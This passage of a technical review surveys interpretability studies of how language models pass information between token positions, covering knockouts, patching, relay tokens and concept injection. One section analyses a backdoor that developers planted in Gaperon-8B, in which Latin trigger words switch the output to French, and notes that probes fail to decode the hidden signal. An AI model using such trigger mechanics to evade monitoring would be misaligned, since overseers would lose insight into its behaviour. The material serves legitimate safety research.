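Meanwhile, the model builds up information about the subject at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there, took the 50 highest-ranked words, and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

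Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output at the last position. With the subject blocked, this fell to 30.2%. The heads were not simply copying the top-ranked word from the subject's own state, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 during these extractions. Some heads seem to store part of the fact themselves. In about three in ten extractions, a head's value and output matrices already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, most of them between layers 24 and 45, from the middle of the model to near the top.

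The heads still depend on the layers below them. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's states with ones from early layers, extractions fell by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other words had less effect, since one layer of processing was enough to raise the extraction rate from 5% to 59%. The words that express the relation can be copied after little processing, whereas the subject needs many layers.

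The 60% drop doesn't measure how much of the information takes the direct route, because some of it may have crossed in layers below the blocked window, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

### Multilingual and Mamba models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockouts on XGLM (32 layers), EuroLLM (42 layers) and mT5, which processes the prompt in one stack of layers and generates text in another. Each window covered about 18% of the layers. Blocking the subject disrupted the models' answers most in the later layers of all three models, with little difference between languages.

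The pattern for the relation was less orderly. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject words did the most damage in the early layers but still had an effect up to the last layer. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the late layers. Knockout cannot separate the relation from everything else those words convey, such as the language in which to answer.

Fierro and colleagues therefore used patching, inserting the last-position state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language with a different subject. The model then applied the relation from the English prompt to the other prompt's subject. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the inserted state first encoded only the relation, and at higher layers it also encoded the language of the answer. The patching results support the idea of a query more strongly than the timing of the drops does, because they show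 that the last-position state determines what the model takes from the subject.

Their results also show that in most of the languages other than English, MLPs at the last position often produced the answer without an attention layer producing it first. In these models, an attention head may bring over the subject, and an MLP at the last position may then derive the answer from it.

Each layer of a Mamba model carries a running state along the text and updates it at every token, instead of using attention heads. This update can be rewritten as a table of how strongly each token affects each later one. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set selected entries in this table to zero, using windows of nine layers. They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models had completed correctly. Blocking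 the subject in the late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer in every model.

The results for the relation again differed from those for the subject. GPT-2 depended on the relation most in the very early layers, and Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformers, showed the same pattern. The Mamba models depended on it mainly in the later layers. Geva and colleagues' finding that the model reads the subject fairly late is therefore more general than their finding about the relation.

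When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's effect on itself over the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation yet, but a knockout can evidently change an answer for reasons other than the loss of information, which makes knockout results harder to interpret.

### Replacing the prompt's states above a given layer

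Instead of blocking attention, researchers can leave it in place and damage what it would copy. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, did this to every position except the current one, in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They used two main interventions, which test different things:

- **Noise.** They replaced the earlier positions' states at layer k with random vectors of the same length. If the answer survives, the model needs nothing more from the prompt above layer k.
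- **Freezing.** They kept the earlier positions' states as they were at layer k and gave these to all higher layers. The producing position can still read the prompt, but only in this unfinished form. If the answer survives, the prompt's states needed no further processing.

Three of the models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, have 32 layers each. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the prompt's states in the top half of the layers, these models named the capitals of 194 countries about as well as usual. Noise in those states was harmless only in roughly the top 30% of the layers. So between about 50% and 70% of the depth, the models still read the prompt, but the states produced by the lower half were enough for the task.

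Swapping single words gave a similar boundary. In "What is the capital of Italy?", Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. In the lower layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the models still answered "Rome", since they had already read the word's information in earlier layers.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a related test on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with ten grade-school math problems. The test skipped one layer at a time, only at positions up to a randomly chosen point, and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed almost nothing at later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. The same layers did matter for the next-word prediction at the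 position where they ran. In the upper half of this model, the computation at a prompt position apparently serves mostly to predict the word that comes right after it, and has little effect on later positions.

Skipping a layer tests whether it writes anything useful for later positions, so it is more like freezing than noise. It doesn't show whether later positions still read what the lower layers wrote. Csordás and colleagues tested this on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's state with an average over many texts. In an arithmetic problem, each token mattered until about the middle of the model and very little after that.

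Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a different result for arithmetic. In Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, noise hurt performance unless it was confined to the top 10% of the layers, and removing attention from the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance in all cases. The models, problems and replacements all differ between the two sets of results. An average state is close to what the upper layers normally receive, while a random vector at every earlier position could disrupt those layers even if they no longer needed information from the prompt. The noise results may therefore overestimate the layer at which the model stops reading the prompt.

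*All for One* (2025) uses a more careful replacement to test when reading begins in mental arithmetic. It replaces a token's state with the average of that token's states across many inputs. The average keeps what the model has computed about a number alone and removes information from the rest of the prompt. The paper concludes that the calculation happens at the last token, after information from the other tokens has reached it.

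Engineers already use the freezing result to save computation. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes an inference method that stops updating a growing share of the early tokens in the deeper layers while the model processes the prompt. The rationale is that shallower layers have already passed these tokens' information forward.

### How a head finds the right position

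A prompt about Beats Music contains only one company to look up, but a story may contain several similar items, and a head must then have some way to select the right one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer, and Carla might then fill another with coffee. A question then follows about what Carla believes her container holds.

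According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second of its kind. One copy of the ID for "second" stays at "coffee" as an address, and another reaches the last position of the prompt as a pointer. Attention heads turn the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the heads attend to "coffee" and copy the word itself to the last position. The researchers call the word the payload and the whole mechanism a lookback.

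A pointer can select a word by matching the address at that word, without containing any information about the word itself. Suppose the address at "beer" is (4, 0) and the address at "coffee" is (0, 4). The pointer (0, 1) has dot products of 0 and 4 with these addresses, so softmax gives "coffee" about 98% of the attention. Changing the pointer to (1, 0) gives that share to "beer" instead.

Prakash and colleagues tested for the pointer by patching the state at the final colon of the prompt with one from a second story. That story had different drinks and the characters in reverse order, so its right answer was the first drink, tea. If the patched state already held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output the original story's first drink, "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

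Both predictions came true, at different depths. Patches in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patches above layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model must therefore have retrieved the drink between layers 52 and 56, at 65 to 70% of the depth. For about 18 layers before that, the last position held information about where to find the drink, but not the drink itself. A J-lens readout or a probe for drinks at that position might have found nothing, even though the model had already done part of the computation.

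The pointer itself depends on an earlier lookup. The model encodes the ordering IDs of the characters and objects at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and copies them to the drink tokens by layers 33 to 38. The IDs of the character and object in the question reach the last position by layer 34, where heads use them as pointers to find the matching drink's ordering ID. The second lookup then uses that ID to fetch the drink. When a story also states that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback, in layers 24 to 31, to work out what the observing character knows.

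The model can therefore read the same story at several layers to answer a single question. Each lookup can happen only after earlier layers have supplied its pointer, which may be the general reason why Geva and colleagues found that the relation arrives before the subject.

### Two-step questions and late intermediate answers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process through six models, using questions from a set of about 82,000. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately.

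To see when "John Lennon" appeared, they copied the state at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. To find the layer at which information moved from "Imagine" to the last position, they combined knockouts in windows of seven layers with readouts at the last position. The table gives the average layer for each event.

| Model | Layers | First answer appears (correct) | First answer appears (wrong) | Information moves (correct) | Information moves (wrong) |
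|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

When the models answered correctly, the first answer always appeared before information started to move, which happened 31 to 40% of the way up the layers. That is lower than the middle-upper layers Geva and colleagues reported, partly because Biran and colleagues recorded the first sign of movement rather than the layers where blocking it did the most harm.

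When Llama 3 8B answered wrongly, the order was reversed. Information left "Imagine" at layer 7.5 on average, but "John Lennon" did not appear there until layer 11.9. The last position seems to have read the word too early. Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 7B show the same reversal, but the other three models do not, so early reading can't explain every failure. Biran and colleagues also used a looser criterion for wrong answers, counting any change in the output as a sign of movement, which could make the movement appear earlier.

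The second step has to happen above the layer where "John Lennon" forms, because of the ordering rule. Biran and colleagues suspected that the upper layers sometimes don't contain the knowledge required for this step, even when the lower layers could have retrieved the name of Lennon's spouse.

Back-patching tests whether a model answers wrongly because it computes an intermediate result too late, with too few layers left to use it. Biran and colleagues took a state from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer, so that the model could process the late result with layers it had already passed. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 70B, it corrected about 57% at either "Imagine" or the last position. At the last position of Llama 2 13B, it worked most often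 when the state moved from an upper layer to a low one, as one would expect if the model had run out of layers.

These percentages are an upper limit on what the method could do in practice. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked, and an 80-layer model has 3,160 such combinations. Some wrong answers may have become right by chance over so many attempts. Still, the result shows that many of these models had the necessary knowledge, but in layers where the normal order of computation could no longer use it.

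Newer models also take the two steps at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* showed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with swaps about 17% of the model's depth apart. If every step took that many layers, the model's workspace layers would have room for about three steps, but some steps take fewer. In Opus 4.5's arithmetic example, 42 followed 21 after only about 8% of the depth.

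Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of sequence in Llama models and did not find it. If a model combines two numbers before using a third, the third should stay important up to a higher layer than the first two. In their arithmetic example, the later numbers stopped mattering at about the same depth as the earlier ones. Questions with more steps did not make the model rely on deeper layers either.

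The two findings are compatible if the last position collects all the numbers by the middle of the model and then calculates by itself. Erasing a number's state in later layers would then have no effect, however many steps remained. Opus 4.5 appears to work this way. Its successive results appeared at the final token, and patching confirmed that the calculation depended on them at the depths where they appeared. It's harder to explain why longer problems did not use more of the Llama models' layers. Those models may compute less of the answer step by step, or the measure may be too coarse to show it.

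### Names, long passages and triggers

Most of the evidence for reading in the middle layers comes from prompts that ask for a single fact. Copying a name exactly is simpler but uses later layers. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, prompts that mention a friend called Einstein and then ask for the friend's name. They combined several runs so that the last position could read the name only in a chosen window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The other words in the prompt could not attend to the name, so they could not relay it.

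When the window lay in the first half of the model, the model never produced the name. Success rose steeply around layer 20, fell around layer 24, and rose again near the end. With 12-layer windows, it was highest near the end, where it approached full recovery. He and colleagues then did the reverse and removed attention to the name in eight layers at a time by setting its weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the weights on all other words unchanged. The model failed most often when they removed attention just past the middle or at the end, and almost never around layer 24 in four of the five prompt formats.

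The early layers still contribute something. In another version of the experiment, the layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, but for them it held an unrelated name. The success rate generally rose, especially for windows near the end, even though this change should have made the task harder. Attending to the position early seems to help the late layers locate it again, even when the early layers read the wrong name there. A pointer to the position would have this effect, although He and colleagues did not test for one.

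Models can also need the upper layers to read longer passages. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked their models to extract an answer from a paragraph. Mistral 7B reached its normal score only when they left the paragraph's states unchanged up to layer 30 of 32. With noise, neither Mistral nor Yi fully recovered at any layer. Noise also substantially lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral when they summarized news articles. These answers are several words long and must match the source, so a model has to look up the text repeatedly, whereas it can name a capital after one lookup.

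A language-switching trigger shows the opposite pattern. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a hidden trigger during training. When three particular Latin words (nine tokens) follow an English text, the model continues in French.

The last position picks up the trigger very early. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's token vectors with noise, so that the model continued in English. They then restored the original state at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it in the lowest layers did little to make the model switch back to French. The effect rose sharply around layers 4 and 5, and most of the signal had arrived by layer 7. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of it. The layer at which the effect begins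 depends somewhat on the method. At layer 3, the restored state recovered 1% of the effect when the other trigger tokens were replaced with noise, but 47% when they were replaced with common English words.

Knockout experiments gave similar results. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked access to the trigger tokens in the late layers alone, the model still switched to French. As they extended the block to earlier layers, the effect weakened gradually until layer 17. Blocking from layer 0 prevented the switch, however many further layers they blocked. Attention in layer 17 supplied about 22% of the effect on average, but the share varied widely between prompts, and the role of attention in that layer remains unclear.

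After this early transfer, the signal stays at the last position until the MLP in the final layer turns it into French words. Probes trained to recognize French classified the state as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet when Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the state at any layer, the switch to French disappeared, so the concept was in use the whole time even though those probes could not decode it.

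The model may read the trigger this early because of the trigger's position. Kulumba and colleagues always placed it at the end of the prompt, so its last token is the producing position and the information has at most eight tokens to cross. The early layers may simply be combining neighboring tokens into a unit, much as GPT-2 XL assembles "Beats Music" at the subject's last token before any later position looks it up. If the trigger stood several sentences earlier, the producing position might well read it in the middle layers.

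## Prompt content passed on through intermediate tokens

In "John hates parties," the state at "hates" cannot reflect what John hates, because "parties" comes later. The comma is the first position after the whole clause, so if attention heads gather the clause's information there, later positions can copy it from one place instead of several.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a relay of this kind in Pythia-2.8b, an open-weight model. In their stories, one character hates parties and another loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should give "nervous" a higher score than "excited". The dislike can travel there in four steps:

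1. Heads at the comma attend to "John", "hates" and "parties" and add what they copy to the comma's residual stream.
2. From the next layer up, the comma's keys and values contain this information.
3. Heads at the second "John" and at "feels" attend to the comma and copy the dislike to their own positions.
4. In still higher layers, heads at "very" copy it from those two positions and raise the score of "nervous".

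The word "hates" can influence the answer this way even if "very" never attends to it, but "very" has less control over what it receives. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a position can adjust how much it takes from a particular source only when it attends to that source directly. Information that arrives through a comma is mixed with all the other information stored at the comma.

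To measure how much the commas contribute, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention weights and replaced the value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing them only at the commas reduced the gap between the scores of "nervous" and "excited" by 37%, and replacing them only at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%. Punctuation became more important as the distance between the preferences and the rest of the story grew. When the preferences ended in full stops and the story continued directly, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the words before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of those words.

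Label words can have the same role. A prompt for classifying reviews may contain a few examples, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative". Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, stopped these labels from attending to the text before them in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the first five layers this changed the models' answers considerably, but in the last five it had almost no effect. Their evidence that the models then use the labels to produce the answer is mostly correlational: in the deeper layers, the label that received more attention from the last position tended to be the answer. They also replaced the examples with stored states of the label words, which made the model 1.8 times as fast. Accuracy fell only a little, which is better evidence that the labels hold most of what the model needs from the examples.

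### Why knockout can miss a relay

Attention knockout between a concept's position and the position producing the word blocks only the direct route between them. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) explain this limitation of their own experiment in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They studied vision-language models, which process an image as a series of tokens in the same sequence as the text. In one test, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B an image, then a yes-or-no question about it. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers, accuracy on 250 questions fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%.

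Every position except the answer position could still attend to the question. The punctuation after the question and the instruction to answer yes or no therefore carried some of its content, and the answer position could attend to those tokens. The drop of 5.6 percentage points measures only what attending to the question directly adds to this indirect access.

The experiment doesn't show how much content took the indirect path. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the model's accuracy could fall only about nine points before reaching chance. Abhinandan and colleagues infer the path from how transformers work, and say that a wider knockout, which also covered the tokens in between, gave less clear results.

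The same ambiguity affects their result for prompts with the question before the image. Blocking the answer position's attention to the question changed accuracy by just 0.4 points, and they conclude that the model hardly reads the question in this order. But the image tokens come after the question and can attend to it, and their states changed when the researchers asked a different question about the same picture. The question could therefore have reached the answer through the image tokens, so the knockout alone does not establish the conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because the answer position also attended to the question less than half as much as in the other order, and the model often settled early on a wrong answer.

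### Blocking each connection separately

Testing for a relay requires blocking three connections: from the source to the producing position, from the source to the relay, and from the relay to the producing position. Blocking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, 2 from the direct route and 3 from the relay. Blocking either route leaves the answer ahead, and only blocking both removes the lead. It helps to measure the scores as well as the final answer, because blocking the relay shrinks the lead from 5 points to 2 without changing the chosen word.

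Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, used this design on three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The models had to judge whether a request was safe in the situation an image showed. Each request had two versions that differed in one word. For example, a user might show a picture of a railing at a cliff edge and ask "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" For each version, the researchers subtracted the score of "No" from the score of "Yes". They called the difference between the two results the verdict gap.

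The source is the changed word, and the relay is the text after it, including the formatting tokens that the chat template adds before the answer. The table compares the share of the verdict gap that remained in the three models with the share expected under each simple account.

| Blocked connection | If only the direct route matters | If only the relay matters | If either route is enough | Verdict gap that remained |
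|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position to changed word | Gap disappears | Gap stays | Gap stays | At least 92% |
| Later text to changed word | Gap stays | Gap disappears | Gap stays | 55–70% |
| Final position to later text | Gap stays | Gap disappears | Gap stays | 18–51% |
| Final position to both | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | 12–20% |

The results are closest to the relay account, but they also suggest that the direct route contributes when the relay is blocked. In one model, 51% of the gap remained when the final position lost access to the later text, and no more than 20% remained when it also lost access to the changed word.

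Blocking the second half of the relay, from the later text to the final position, did more damage than blocking the first half, from the changed word to the later text. There are probably two reasons. Blocking the second half also removes the rest of the request, which the model needs to judge anything. And each block covered only about an eighth of the layers, so the later text could still pick up the changed word in the other layers. Because the blocks were partial, the 92% in the first row isn't the result of cutting the direct route completely.

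Activation patching gave a matching sequence. The verdict depended on the state of the changed word in the early layers, the later text in the middle layers, and the final position in the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the shift to the final position came at layer 45 of 64.

Intermediate tokens can also fail to pick up a concept that the model represents at the source. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues edited images to add a hazard, such as a red traffic light, and three models judged the unsafe version safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard. They traced the loss to the step from the image to the text after it. When they strengthened that text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most toward "unsafe", the models caught 32 of 59 missed hazards, while four other methods caught at most 18.

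#### When a knockout changes the route

A model may switch to another route when its usual one is blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that when the direct route from the image was disrupted, models could still do the task by relying on the text tokens. So a model that answers correctly after a connection is blocked can manage without that connection, but may normally use it.

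To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses, the researchers ran it on two images with the same question. In one run, they replaced the question tokens' states in every layer with those from the other, so that the question tokens and the image tokens supported different answers. The model's answer showed which tokens it relied on.

| Task | Answers that followed the text tokens, simple shapes | Answers that followed the text tokens, photographs |
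|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say how two objects are placed relative to each other | 98% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

So the route depends on the task, and for the third task also on the kind of image. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens carried more of the information for naming objects, although accuracy stayed about the same.

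Salazar and colleagues left the special formatting tokens out of both groups, so a route they classify as direct could still pass through a chat-template token. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues counted those tokens as part of the relay, and their results make this plausible.

### Relays that carry a pointer

An intermediate token that passes on prompt content does not have to carry the answer itself. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model produces the letter at a colon after the question.

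As Prakash and colleagues did with their stories, they copied states from another run, here one with a different picture and question. A copied letter would make the model output the other run's letter, while a copied location would make it output the letter at that location in the current picture. States copied at the colon in layers 23 to 29 produced the letter at the copied location, so the colon held a pointer to a panel in those layers. From layer 30 on, the copied states produced the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases, so the colon by then held the letter itself.

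The model works out this pointer at the word "star", where sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the image. Another sixteen heads at the colon, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then copy the pointer from the question. Gandikota and colleagues call these relay heads. When they stopped the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to sixteen random heads in the same layers.

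They also tested whether the relay heads alone could carry the pointer from "star" to the colon. They altered the pointer at "star" in one run, then let only the relay heads read from that altered word in a second, otherwise unchanged run. The model gave the letter from the new location in 89% of cases. This is unusually direct evidence for a relay, because nothing from the altered run could reach the colon any other way.

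Once the pointer is at the colon, other heads there use it to find the panel and read its letter directly from the image tokens. A single answer can therefore depend on a relay for the location and on direct reading for the content, and blocking either would stop the model from answering correctly. The simple accounts in the first table leave out this fourth pattern.

Copying a name from a text follows a similar pattern. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reads the name directly in the second half of its layers. When they stopped the words between the name and the answer from attending to the name, but still let the answer position do so, the model gave another name for the same person in almost half of the responses, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave a wrong name or none at all.

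In those two formats, the late layers at the answer position now attended much less to the name. When He and colleagues restored the original attention weights, almost all responses again named the right person. The words in between had evidently helped the model find the name. Letting those words attend to the name in just two layers, such as 5 and 6, was enough to greatly improve exact copying.

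But these words rarely stored the name. When the answer position could attend to them but not to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong. Adding a true and fairly specific description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", made correct answers more common, though most answers were still wrong. A false description didn't help, and "a human" barely did. So a token that follows a concept doesn't necessarily store a copy of it, and intermediate tokens may carry judgments and locations more readily than exact names.

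### Punctuation in three models

The early findings about commas may not mean that language models generally use punctuation to summarize text. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found large differences in how GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B use punctuation. They trained all three to answer short logic problems with "true", "false" or "unknown". A typical problem is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

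They then ran two opposite tests at each layer:

- **Necessity.** They set the states at the full stops and the question mark to zero and left all other states alone. If accuracy collapses, the model needs the punctuation states at that layer.
- **Sufficiency.** They set every state to zero except those at the full stops and the question mark. If accuracy stays high, these states contain everything the model still needs from the prompt.

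A third test replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another problem, then used a question that could be answered only from that other problem. If the other problem's first sentence was "Ben is purple", the question might be "Is Ben purple?" An answer of "true" would mean that the transplanted state had carried the fact with it.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | Effect of replacing the first full stop |
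|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 | Largest at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | 1 of 24 | Jumps from just over 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then falls back |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None | Negligible |

The layer-4 result in GPT-2 and DeepSeek is probably the best evidence for a relay here. Replacing the words of the first sentence had a strong effect in the lowest layers, but this dropped sharply at the layer where replacing the full stop had its largest effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models move the sentence's content to its full stop in about the first four layers.

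The result for GPT-2's upper layers is weaker evidence. In layers 7 to 11 the question mark alone was enough, but these prompts end with the question, so the question mark is at or near the producing position and may simply have collected the information needed for the answer by then. The full stops were necessary only in layers 0 to 4. At layer 7 they were sufficient without the question mark, and Chauhan and colleagues think their content moves to the question mark at that layer.

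Setting states to zero can also damage a model in ways unrelated to missing information. At layer 4 of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark's state was enough. Yet accuracy was low when the researchers zeroed only the full stops, which left the question mark intact. They suspect that the other words dilute the question mark's information, and accuracy fell as they kept more of those words. But higher layers don't normally receive all-zero states, so mixing zeroed and normal states could itself be the problem.

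It isn't clear why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows compress text more. They rank GPT-2's window as the shortest and Gemma's as the longest, but their own comparison lists 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. Training is another possible cause, since they updated all of GPT-2's weights for the logic problems but used a method that changes far fewer parameters for the other two models.

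*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) reports that the states at articles and punctuation held a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. Deleting such tokens lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. But deleting them also makes a text less like the model's training data, so the lower scores don't by themselves show that these tokens were passing on information from earlier in the prompt.

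### Assessments that form before the reply

In a chat model, the tokens of the user's message may also hold early versions of what the reply will express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the production Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had been trained to continue text but not yet post-trained as an assistant. In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and later says that the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose.

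The researchers applied the J-lens at the word "is" in "my pain is gone", 58% of the way through the layers. For the overdose, the post-trained model's top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the standard dose, they included "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

The word "is" was the same in both messages, but the readout there changed with the dose, so attention must have brought information about the dose to "is", directly or through other words. The example doesn't show whether the model assessed the danger at an earlier word and copied the result, or copied the dose and assessed the danger at "is". Either way, at a later position, the model could read the assessment from "is" in higher layers without working it out from the dose.

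Nine prompts in which the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a late relative's letters, gave similar results. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top of the J-lens in both models during the reply. They also ranked high during the user's message, and higher in the post-trained model than in the base model. This may be because a base model has to predict the user's next word at each position in the message, whereas a post-trained model can use those positions to prepare its reply.

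The Tylenol readout alone does not show that the reply depends on the state at "is". The model could attend to "8000 mg" while generating the reply and assess the danger again. The base model also gave similar replies in these comparisons without showing the same early assessment. Researchers could replace the state at "is" with the one from the 1,000 mg message, leave the dose unchanged, and see whether the reply still contains a warning. If it does, the model might be using the dose directly or reading the same assessment from another word. To tell which, they would also have to replace the states at all the words between the dose and the reply.

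## Concepts planted in the prompt and reported later

In the Tylenol example, the dose stays in the message, so the model can always reassess it. Concept injection avoids this problem by using a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers add a vector for the concept to the model's states while the model processes the text, and later ask the model what it notices. If the concept is lightning and no word in the prompt relates to weather, the model can't work out the answer from the text.

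### Why the injection has to stop before the answer

Suppose researchers run a model twice on the same text. In the first run, they change the state at each prompt position p in layer l:

h_p → h_p + αv

Here v is the vector for "lightning" and α sets its strength. In the second run, they don't change the states. The text after the prompt is the same in both runs, and they add nothing to its states.

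The producing position therefore starts from the same token vector in both runs, and the same weights process it. The runs can differ at this position only in what its attention heads read from earlier positions, and by the ordering rule, only above layer l. If the model names lightning in the first run but not in the second, information about lightning must have reached the producing position from the prompt through the keys and values.

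Swaps made at every position, such as "Soccer" for "Rugby", can't show this, because they also change the state at the position that produces the answer.

Prompt-only injection doesn't distinguish the direct route from a relay, because any position between the prompt and the answer can pick up the concept and pass it on. It rules out the text route only if the text after the injection is fixed. A model that writes its own reply might mention a storm in its first sentence and read that word later. The cleanest experiments therefore supply all the text up to the answer and examine the model's prediction for a single token.

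### "Lightning" in the user's message

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test in which the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. They also supplied the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought and stopped at the quotation mark before the word naming it. When they injected nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" was also among the top J-lens words at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, so the researchers suspected that the model was taking its answer from there.

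They ran the model again while injecting the J-lens vector for another word into the user's message. When they injected the vector for "lightning", the model reported lightning. They tried 100 concepts, and the model named the injected one in most trials.

The injected concept, "lightning", affected the output only where the reply had to name the thought, although earlier positions in the reply could attend to the same altered states. Perhaps the heads retrieve such a concept only when the query at their position is for one, or perhaps they copy it at earlier positions too and later layers don't use it. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

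The paper is also unclear about how far the concept had to travel. The main text describes an injection "at that earlier token position", which would be the comma, but the figure's caption describes one across every token of the user's turn. If the caption is right, the concept crossed from the user's turn into the reply, but could have come from any token in that turn, including the last.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of a concept's vector makes the model report the concept. As in their swap experiments, they separated the small J-lens part from the much larger remainder and scaled both to the same size. They then injected each part separately into the user's message. At its most effective strength, the J-lens part produced correct reports nearly as often as the pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

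Those few reports could have occurred because later layers converted the remainder into J-lens form. To check, the researchers injected the remainder again while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer and at every position. The reports then almost disappeared. So reporting a concept seems to require its J-lens form somewhere between the prompt and the answer. Because the test covered every position, it doesn't show whether heads copy the concept in this form or the model converts it after it arrives.

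### Heads that copy concepts between positions

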